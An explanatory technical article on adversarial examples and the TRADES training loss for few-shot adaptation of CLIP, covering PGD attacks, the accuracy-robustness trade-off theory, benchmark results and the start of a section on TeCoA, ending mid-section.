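# Adversarial Training Objectives for Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models

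## What are adversarial examples, and how is CLIP adapted from a few images?

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and which classifies an image by comparing it with short written descriptions of the candidate classes. Users can adapt CLIP to a new task, such as telling aircraft models apart, with only one to sixteen labelled images per class. Like other image classifiers, CLIP can give a wrong answer when someone changes an image's pixels by an amount too small to see. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training objectives are loss functions that counter this weakness by using adversarial examples in training. Several objectives used with CLIP are based on TRADES, a 2019 loss that adds to the ordinary classification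 loss a penalty for predictions that change when the image is altered.

### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is an image altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a model misclassifies it. The word "small" needs a definition, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping the whole picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fixed in advance a set $S$ of perturbations that the attacker may use. Their choice for images, which most work on CLIP shares, is the set of all perturbations $\delta$ with

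$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the rule caps each value separately and lets the attacker change all of them at once. The cap $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 1/255$ allows a change of one step on that scale. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attack works by coordinating many tiny changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm only roughly measures whether two images look the same to a person. For example, a slight rotation leaves a photograph looking unchanged but far exceeds the budget. Mądry and colleagues left better measures of similarity to future work.

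To find an adversarial example, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the model's loss the most. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, usually cross-entropy. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to that limit.

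Computing that gradient requires access to the model's weights, a condition that researchers call "white-box". This condition is easy to meet for CLIP. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most widely used vision-language models build on publicly released foundations such as CLIP, which gives attackers access to the encoder.

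*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the FAP method, used two PGD steps during training and 100 steps (PGD-100) for evaluation. The training attack set both the step size $\alpha$ and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ to 1/255. Because each step is as large as the whole budget, two steps from the unaltered image can only leave each pixel value unchanged or move it to one end of its allowed range. The training attack therefore takes little compute but searches coarsely, while the evaluation attack has far more chances to find a perturbation that fools the model.

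Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. When measured with PGD, it is an upper bound on the model's true robustness within that budget, because PGD may miss some adversarial versions of an image. To estimate how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from small images and networks quite unlike CLIP, which is one reason researchers also run stronger sets of attacks such as AutoAttack.

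### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, an attacker looks for the allowed perturbation of an image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation chooses parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and makes an ordinary gradient update on the perturbed images. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a two-step attack roughly triples the computation needed for training.

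If the inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed attack could change the model's answer on it. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a small loss under PGD doesn't guarantee this. Still, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10 against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images. This is a concern for few-shot adaptation, which trains only a small number of parameters, although the large pretrained network may partly compensate.

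The formula uses the unaltered image only as the centre of the region that the attacker searches. TRADES adds a separate term for that image.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text and lowered its similarity with all the other texts.

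This training yields a classifier without any further labels. For each class $i$ the user writes a short text $t_i$, such as "a photo of a cat". With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, CLIP's probability for class $i$ among $K$ classes is

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_j))/\tau\big)} .$$

This is a softmax over cosine similarities, each divided by a temperature $\tau$. The text embeddings serve as the final-layer weights that an ordinary classifier would learn, so a new list of class names immediately gives a new classifier. Researchers call this use of CLIP "zero-shot" because it needs no training images from the task. The best model in Radford and colleagues' paper reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image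 network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

The temperature $\tau$ amplifies small differences in cosine similarity. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, and Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. At that cap, a class whose text leads another by 0.05 in cosine similarity receives about 148 times the probability, since $e^{5} \approx 148$. A small change in the direction of the image embedding can therefore turn a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one. An attacker can exploit this with standard PGD by computing the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true class, then following the gradient back through the image encoder to the pixels while keeping the texts fixed.

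### How easily the attack succeeds

Zhou and colleagues measured zero-shot CLIP on the 11 datasets that most of this literature uses. Their model had a ViT-B/32 image encoder, which is fairly small and splits each image into patches 32 pixels wide. The table gives its accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD-100 at $\epsilon = 1/255$.

| Dataset | Content | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
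|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | general objects | 62.10 | 1.57 |
| Caltech101 | general objects | 91.50 | 26.23 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 87.40 | 3.27 |
| Food101 | dishes | 80.50 | 5.03 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 66.90 | 1.73 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 60.40 | 0.30 |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 19.20 | 0.00 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 62.10 | 1.20 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 62.00 | 2.47 |
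| DTD | textures | 43.70 | 5.07 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 45.20 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 61.91 | 4.26 |

A change of one step in 255 lowers CLIP's average accuracy from 61.91% to 4.26%. Accuracy stays above a few per cent only on Caltech101, where CLIP is most accurate before the attack. But high clean accuracy offers little protection by itself, since CLIP's accuracy on pets falls from 87.40% to 3.27%.

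Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 with only ten PGD steps and on ten of these datasets, leaving out UCF101. They obtained 59.60% clean and 2.29% robust accuracy, which supports the same conclusion. On Caltech101, however, they measured a robust accuracy of 14.67%, compared with 26.23% in the earlier work. A shorter attack would normally leave more images correctly classified, so other differences in set-up, perhaps the wording of the class descriptions, must explain the gap. Robust accuracies are therefore safer to compare within one paper than between papers.

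Systems that reuse CLIP's image encoder share this weakness. One example is LLaVA, an assistant that feeds the encoder's output to a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that attacks at $\epsilon = 4/255$ reduced LLaVA's average score for image captions from 100.34 to 9.58 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, and its accuracy on questions about images from 54.55% to 14.04%. Improving the encoder can also make these systems more robust. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaVA by replacing its encoder with a CLIP encoder they had trained on adversarial images, without retraining the rest of the system.

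### Adapting CLIP with k images per class

In the $k$-shot setting, the trainer has $k$ labelled images of each class, where $k$ is usually 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Sixteen shots give 16,000 images for ImageNet, about 1.25% of its training set, and 160 for EuroSAT, which has ten classes. Training minimises the cross-entropy between CLIP's probabilities and the true labels of these images.

Updating a whole network with so little data is risky. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Kaiyang Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning CLIP's entire image encoder worked poorly in this setting. Most work on robustness uses one of two lighter approaches.

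Prompt tuning freezes both encoders and learns a few extra input vectors. CoOp, introduced by Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues, replaces the hand-written words around the class name ("a photo of a") with vectors learned by backpropagating through the frozen text encoder. Later methods also insert learned vectors among the image patches, and FAP uses learned vectors with both the text and image encoders.

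Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the model's own weights by adding a low-rank matrix to each pretrained weight matrix. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, write the new matrix as $W_0 + BA$, where $W_0$ is the $d \times m$ pretrained matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times m$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $m$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model.

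Both methods train only a small fraction of the model's parameters. CoOp with four vectors of 512 numbers each trains 2,048 parameters, in a model of roughly 150 million. LoRA at rank 2 also trains 2,048 for a single 512 × 512 matrix, which holds 262,144, though it usually adapts many matrices. With 16 shots and a ResNet-50 image encoder, CoOp still beat hand-written prompts by around 15 percentage points on average over the 11 datasets. The gain exceeded 45 points on EuroSAT, whose satellite images need a specialised classifier, and was 4.77 points on ImageNet.

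Ordinary adaptation does not make CLIP robust, because it trains only on clean images. Adversarial adaptation keeps the min-max problem, but the outer minimisation updates only the prompt vectors, or only $A$ and $B$, and the expectation over all data becomes an average over the $k$ images of each class.

### The three usual tests

Researchers who adapt CLIP adversarially reuse the tests developed for clean images and add an attack to each. In FAP's evaluation, the attacker computes gradients through the adapted model, including its learned prompts, so the defence does not benefit from hiding the model from the attacker.

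The simplest test measures $k$-shot accuracy on the training classes. Researchers draw $k$ images per class, adapt the model on them and score it on the dataset's full test set. Papers commonly average three runs because, with only one or two images per class, the choice of images can change the result considerably.

A high score there may only mean that the model has specialised. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Kaiyang Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the base-to-new test, which checks for this by dividing each dataset's classes into two equal groups. The model trains on 16 images for each base class and is then tested separately on the base classes and the new ones, for which it is given only the class names. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, CoOp averaged 82.69% on base classes and 63.22% on new ones, while unadapted CLIP scored 69.34% and 74.22%. CoOp therefore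 gained 13 points on the classes it trained on and lost 11 on the rest. CoCoOp, the paper's own method, adjusts the prompt to each image and raised the new-class figure to 71.69%, still below unadapted CLIP. Because the two halves are not equally hard, comparing a method with unadapted CLIP on each half is more informative than comparing its base and new scores. The adversarial version of the test measures each method's clean and robust accuracy on both halves.

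In the cross-dataset test, which goes further from the training data, researchers adapt CLIP on one dataset, usually 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and test it on the ten other datasets without further training. CoOp scored 71.51% on ImageNet and averaged 63.88% on the others, ranging from 93.70% on Caltech101, whose everyday objects resemble ImageNet's, to 18.47% on aircraft models. Papers on robustness often call accuracy under attack in this test "zero-shot adversarial robustness", meaning that the model has not trained on the target dataset, although it has already trained on adversarial images from ImageNet.

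## How does TRADES separate accuracy from robustness?

A classifier can fail under attack because it misclassifies the original image, or because it classifies that image correctly but changes its answer after a small alteration. The min-max training of Mądry and colleagues applies a single loss to the altered image, so it does not distinguish between these failures. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) counted the two failures separately, derived an upper bound on their sum and turned that bound into a training loss. They called the method TRADES, short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

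### Natural, boundary and robust error

The theory is for two classes, with labels $Y=-1$ and $Y=+1$. The model computes a score $f(X)$ for an image $X$, and the sign of the score is its prediction, so $f(X)Y>0$ means that the prediction is correct. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero. With $\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)$ for the set of all images within the perturbation budget of $X$, Zhang and colleagues work with three error rates:

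- Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)=\Pr[f(X)Y\le 0]$, is the share of unaltered images that the model misclassifies. It equals one minus clean accuracy.
- Boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)=\Pr[f(X)Y>0 \text{ and } f(X)f(X')\le 0 \text{ for some } X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)]$, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.
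- Robust error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\Pr[f(X')Y\le 0 \text{ for some } X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)]$, is the share of images on which a perfect attacker would succeed.

These satisfy

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The share of images on which the attacker can succeed is the sum of natural error and boundary error, because each such image counts towards exactly one of them. If the model already misclassifies the unaltered image, the attacker doesn't need to change it, and the image counts towards natural error. If the model classifies the unaltered image correctly, some allowed alteration must flip the sign of the score, so the image is within $\epsilon$ of the boundary and counts towards boundary error.

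The same decomposition works for more than two classes. At $\epsilon=1/255$, zero-shot CLIP averages 61.91% clean accuracy and 4.26% robust accuracy, which correspond to a natural error of 38.09% and a boundary error of at least 57.65%. Most of CLIP's errors under attack are therefore on images that it classifies correctly without the attack.

### An example in which accuracy and robustness conflict

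Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They divided this interval into pieces of length $\epsilon$, and the true label alternates from piece to piece. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the label is negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.

The Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the likelier label at every point, follows this pattern exactly and makes no natural errors. But every point lies within 0.1 of a place where the label changes. An attacker can move an input from 0.13, which is positive, to 0.09, which the classifier labels negative. A similar attack works at every point, so the robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the inputs, but no attack can change its answer.

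| | Bayes-optimal classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

No classifier can get the robust error below 1/2 here. Each point in a negative piece can be paired with the positive point 0.1 to its right. If the classifier withstands every attack on the negative point, it must also label the positive point "negative", so at most one point in each pair can be classified correctly under every attack.

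Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, objected that photographs are not like the interval example. Researchers choose budgets too small for people to notice the change, so a person looking at the pictures is both accurate and robust, and a good enough classifier could be as well. The conflict in the interval example would also persist with unlimited data, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrinks as the labelled training set grows.

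They attributed the trade-off to limited data, and used a linear model to show that even correctly labelled extra examples can increase error. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, w)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. Many weight vectors fit this example, and training gives the smallest, $(0,0,w)$. If we add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,w)$. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by $\tfrac12$. If the inputs have more than three times as much variance along the second direction as along the first, the average error on ordinary inputs goes up.

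This seems the better explanation for images, and it suggests that the conflict should be sharpest when labelled images are scarce. Each training run still requires a compromise. Zhang and colleagues aimed to let the trainer choose it by weighting natural and boundary error differently.

### From error rates to a loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise these error rates directly, because each is an average of zeros and ones that usually stays the same when the model's parameters change slightly. Training usually minimises a surrogate loss instead, a function $\phi(f(X)Y)$ that varies continuously with the score and is large when the score has the wrong sign. Examples are the hinge loss $\phi(\alpha)=\max\{1-\alpha,0\}$ and the logistic loss $\phi(\alpha)=\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$.

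A surrogate is useful only if making it small also leads to correct predictions. Zhang and colleagues require it to be classification-calibrated. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the label is positive at some input. A score of $\alpha$ then has expected loss

$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest expected surrogate loss over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest over scores that are zero or have the sign of the less likely label. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta)>H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta\ne\tfrac12$, so a score without the right sign can never reach the lowest expected loss. With the hinge loss and $\eta=0.8$, the lowest expected loss is 0.4, at a score of 1. Among scores without the right sign, the lowest is 1, at a score of 0.

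The size of this gap determines a function $\psi$ that relates surrogate loss to error rate. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, and the gap of 0.6 in the example matches $\psi(2\eta-1)$. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in 2006 that a model's natural error exceeds the lowest possible natural error, $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$, by at most $\psi^{-1}(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}_\phi^*)$. Here $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the model's average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, and $\mathcal{R}_\phi^*$ is the lowest average any model could reach.

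Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues extends this bound to robust error. It holds for every data distribution, every measurable score function, every $\lambda>0$ and every non-negative classification-calibrated surrogate with $\phi(0)\ge 1$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}_\phi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

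A model's robust error exceeds the best possible natural error by at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how well the model fits the labels of unaltered images. The second is the average penalty for disagreement between the model's score for an image and its score for the worst allowed alteration of that image.

The decomposition splits robust error into natural and boundary error, and the 2006 result bounds the natural part. For the boundary part, Zhang and colleagues drop the condition that the model classifies the image correctly and count every image near the boundary, which cannot lower the count. An image lies near the boundary exactly when some $X'$ gives $f(X')f(X)\le 0$. For the surrogates they list, $\phi$ is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, so replacing the count with $\phi$ cannot lower the number either. Dropping the correctness condition also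 removes the label $Y$ from the second part of the bound, which is why the smoothness term in TRADES uses no labels.

An upper bound can be true and still useless if it is far too high. Theorem 3.2 addresses this worry with a matching lower bound. Write $S$ for the second part of the bound, the expected worst-case disagreement. If $\phi(x)$ also tends to zero as $x$ grows, then for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\xi>0$ there are a data distribution, a score function and a $\lambda$ with $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}=\theta$ and

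$$\psi(\theta-S)\;\le\;\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}_\phi^*\;\le\;\psi(\theta-S)+\xi .$$

The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one means that the bound is exact up to $\xi$ in this case. No tighter bound on the same quantities can therefore hold for all distributions and classifiers, so any improvement needs assumptions about the data or the model.

The theorem guarantees only that such a worst case exists. In the proof, the data consist of two points where the positive label is more likely, and the model predicts "negative" at both. It has no decision boundary between them, so $S$ shrinks towards zero with $\lambda$ and all the excess error is natural error. This stable but wrong classifier is very different from an image classifier with many data points near its boundary.

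Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on real data by training a small network to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s at $\epsilon=0.1$. The two sides of the inequality differed by only 0.0059 to 0.0068 across four values of $\lambda$, and they concluded that the bound is tight. But the task is so easy that robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds. The small gap is reassuring for this task, but the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be on a harder one.

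The theorems suggest training the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the bound without $\psi^{-1}$, which Zhang and colleagues omitted for simplicity, using $\lambda$ to compensate. In the interval example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a very small $\lambda$ leads to the constant classifier.

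### The loss for more than two classes

Image datasets have tens or hundreds of classes, and there Zhang and colleagues called their method a heuristic extension of the theory. They replaced $\phi$ by a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy, and moved $\lambda$ outside it, where its inverse became an ordinary multiplier. In the form that most later work uses, which *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) writes out, the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

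$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)}_{\text{clean term}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)}_{\text{smoothness term}},\qquad \beta=1/\lambda .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another. With $p=f(x)$ for the unaltered image and $q=f(x')$ for the altered one, it is

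$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives a different number, and Zhang and colleagues allowed either order.

The choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence in the smoothness term affects training but not the attack. The cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$ equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p$, which measures how uncertain the clean prediction is. Altering the image does not change that entropy, so the same attack maximises both. Updating the model's parameters can change it, so training with cross-entropy also penalises uncertain clean predictions.

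The guarantee does not carry over to this loss. In *THAT*, Zuxuan Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the bound is tight only for two classes. They also found that TRADES training was unstable and failed to converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They attributed this to the nearly one thousand classes with tiny probabilities in the KL sum, which together dominate the loss but hardly ever affect the predicted class.

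The instability has been observed, but the explanation for it is open to doubt. Each class enters the sum with weight $p_i$, and the gradient with respect to its raw score on the altered image is $q_i-p_i$. Both the weight and the gradient are close to zero for a class that the model considers very unlikely before and after the attack. These unlikely classes can still matter if their probabilities add up to a sizeable share, as may happen in a robust ImageNet model that is seldom confident.

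### The training algorithm

Each training step of TRADES goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the current predictions $f(x_i)$.
2. Copy each image and add faint random noise: $x_i'=x_i+0.001\cdot\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, where $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is a standard Gaussian draw for every pixel value.
3. Take $K$ PGD steps on $x_i'$ that raise $\mathrm{KL}(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i'))$ instead of the cross-entropy with the true label.
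4. Compute the clean term plus $\beta$ times the smoothness term for each image, average over the batch and update the model's parameters by one gradient step.

The attack in step 3 alters the image to push the model's prediction away from its prediction on the original image, whether or not the original prediction is correct. In step 4, the gradient passes through both predictions, so the update can bring the two closer by changing either one.

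TRADES would not work without the noise in step 2. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the raw score of class $i$ on the altered image is $q_i-p_i$. If the attack started from the unaltered image, $q$ would equal $p$ and the KL divergence would be at its minimum of zero. The gradients for the scores, and therefore for every pixel, would also be zero, so PGD would not change the image in any of its $K$ steps. The smoothness term would then be zero for every image, and TRADES would reduce to ordinary training on clean images. A cross-entropy attack can start from the unaltered image because its gradient on the raw score of the true class is $q_i-1$, which is not zero unless the model gives that class a probability of 1.

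Very little noise is enough to make $q$ differ from $p$ and produce a small gradient. Since PGD uses only the gradient's sign, the first step is as long as any other. A typical noise value is 0.001 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), a step size of 0.007 and $K=10$.

### What a label-free smoothness term leaves out

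The table compares TRADES with training on adversarial images alone, using four combinations of predictions in a two-class problem. Losses are calculated with natural logarithms, and the last column shows the loss under Mądry and colleagues' method for the same altered image.

| Probability of the true class, unaltered → altered | Clean term | Smoothness term (before multiplying by β) | Cross-entropy on the altered image |
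|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 → 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 → 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 → 0.6 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

When the model gives the true class a probability of 0.1 both before and after the attack, its answer is wrong but stable, and the smoothness term is zero. Only the clean term penalizes the mistake. The smoothness term is also the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 as for a fall from 0.9 to 0.4, although the rise brings the model to the right answer. A higher $\beta$ makes the total loss depend more on consistency and less on accuracy.

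Having separate terms for accuracy and robustness lets the trainer adjust each one separately, but it makes the method depend on good clean predictions. If those are poor, the smoothness term keeps poor predictions stable under adversarial perturbation. For example, CLIP starts at 19.20% clean accuracy when classifying aircraft models, so most of the correction there has to come from the clean term.

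*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) isolates the effect of the training loss on CIFAR-10 by training two models on images from the same kind of attack, one that maximises the KL divergence. Cross-entropy gave 88.21% clean and 48.53% robust accuracy. The TRADES loss gave 82.74% and 51.91%, so it gained 3.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy. With most of the other attacks tried, TRADES was also more robust than cross-entropy training.

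The robustness term in TRADES doesn't use labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues noted. Raghunathan and colleagues used unlabelled images in a similar way to reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They added unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and trained the robust model to keep its predictions on them close to those of an ordinary classifier. Both clean and robust accuracy were higher than with plain adversarial training, and the gains were largest when the labelled set was small.

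The balance between the terms also shifts during training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured gradients and found that the clean term dominates TRADES in the first epochs. This is probably because an untrained network gives similar probabilities for every image, so an attack has little effect on them. CLIP, by contrast, is already fairly accurate and very easy to attack when adaptation begins, so the smoothness term should be large from the first step.

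### Results on CIFAR-10, then and now

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of $\beta$ by training a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
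| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Clean accuracy falls more for each point of robust accuracy gained as $\beta$ grows. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, which is much easier, raising $\beta$ over the same range with a perturbation budget of 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

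With a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy, or 56.43% when the attack took 1,000 steps. A model trained with Mądry and colleagues' loss reached 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy. With $\beta=1$, TRADES did better than that model on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%, so it was not simply trading accuracy for robustness.

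Zhang and colleagues also trained the same network with older penalties for unstable predictions. Training with one that compares each image with a randomly noised copy gave 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy. Smoothness against random noise evidently does not protect against perturbations chosen to fool the network, so the inner attack is essential to TRADES. Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to win the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions and used small photographs from 200 classes. Attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool their entry than to fool the runner-up.

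The same TRADES model's accuracy fell from about 57% to 53.08% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Mądry and colleagues' model fell by a similar amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so TRADES still led by about nine points. In some TRADES training runs, robustness is overestimated by more than four points, according to *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024).

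CIFAR-10 classifiers have improved a lot since then, and many of the best still train with the TRADES loss. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Juntao Wu, Song et al., AAAI 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255, using TRADES with $\beta=3$, a large vision transformer and synthetic training images from a diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) keeps the TRADES loss and adds a term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model. It reaches 95.13% and 72.03% with a smaller transformer and 50 million synthetic images.

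Training on this much data seems to have changed the effect of $\beta$. When Juntao Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 for the smaller transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%. In 2019, raising $\beta$ still increased robustness. The networks also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Raghunathan and colleagues' view that the trade-off comes largely from too little data.

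The original TRADES loss is no longer the best in every setting. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives an alternative from newer theory about surrogate losses. On CIFAR-100, it beat TRADES by 1.12 points in robust accuracy and 2.54 points in clean accuracy with the same network. Robustness also still comes with lower clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model.

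## How is the loss rewritten for a model that matches images with text?

TRADES needs only a list of class probabilities for an image and another for its adversarial version, so most of the formula also applies to CLIP, but CLIP's class weights are text embeddings. In 2022, researchers based adversarial training on image-text similarities, using only adversarial images. In 2024, FAP split that loss into a clean term and a smoothness term, and also let training change the text embeddings.

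### The TeCoA loss

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) wanted CLIP to withstand attacks on tasks for which it had seen no training images. Standard adversarial training did badly at this. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), such training breaks the alignment between image and text embeddings that zero-shot classification depends on.

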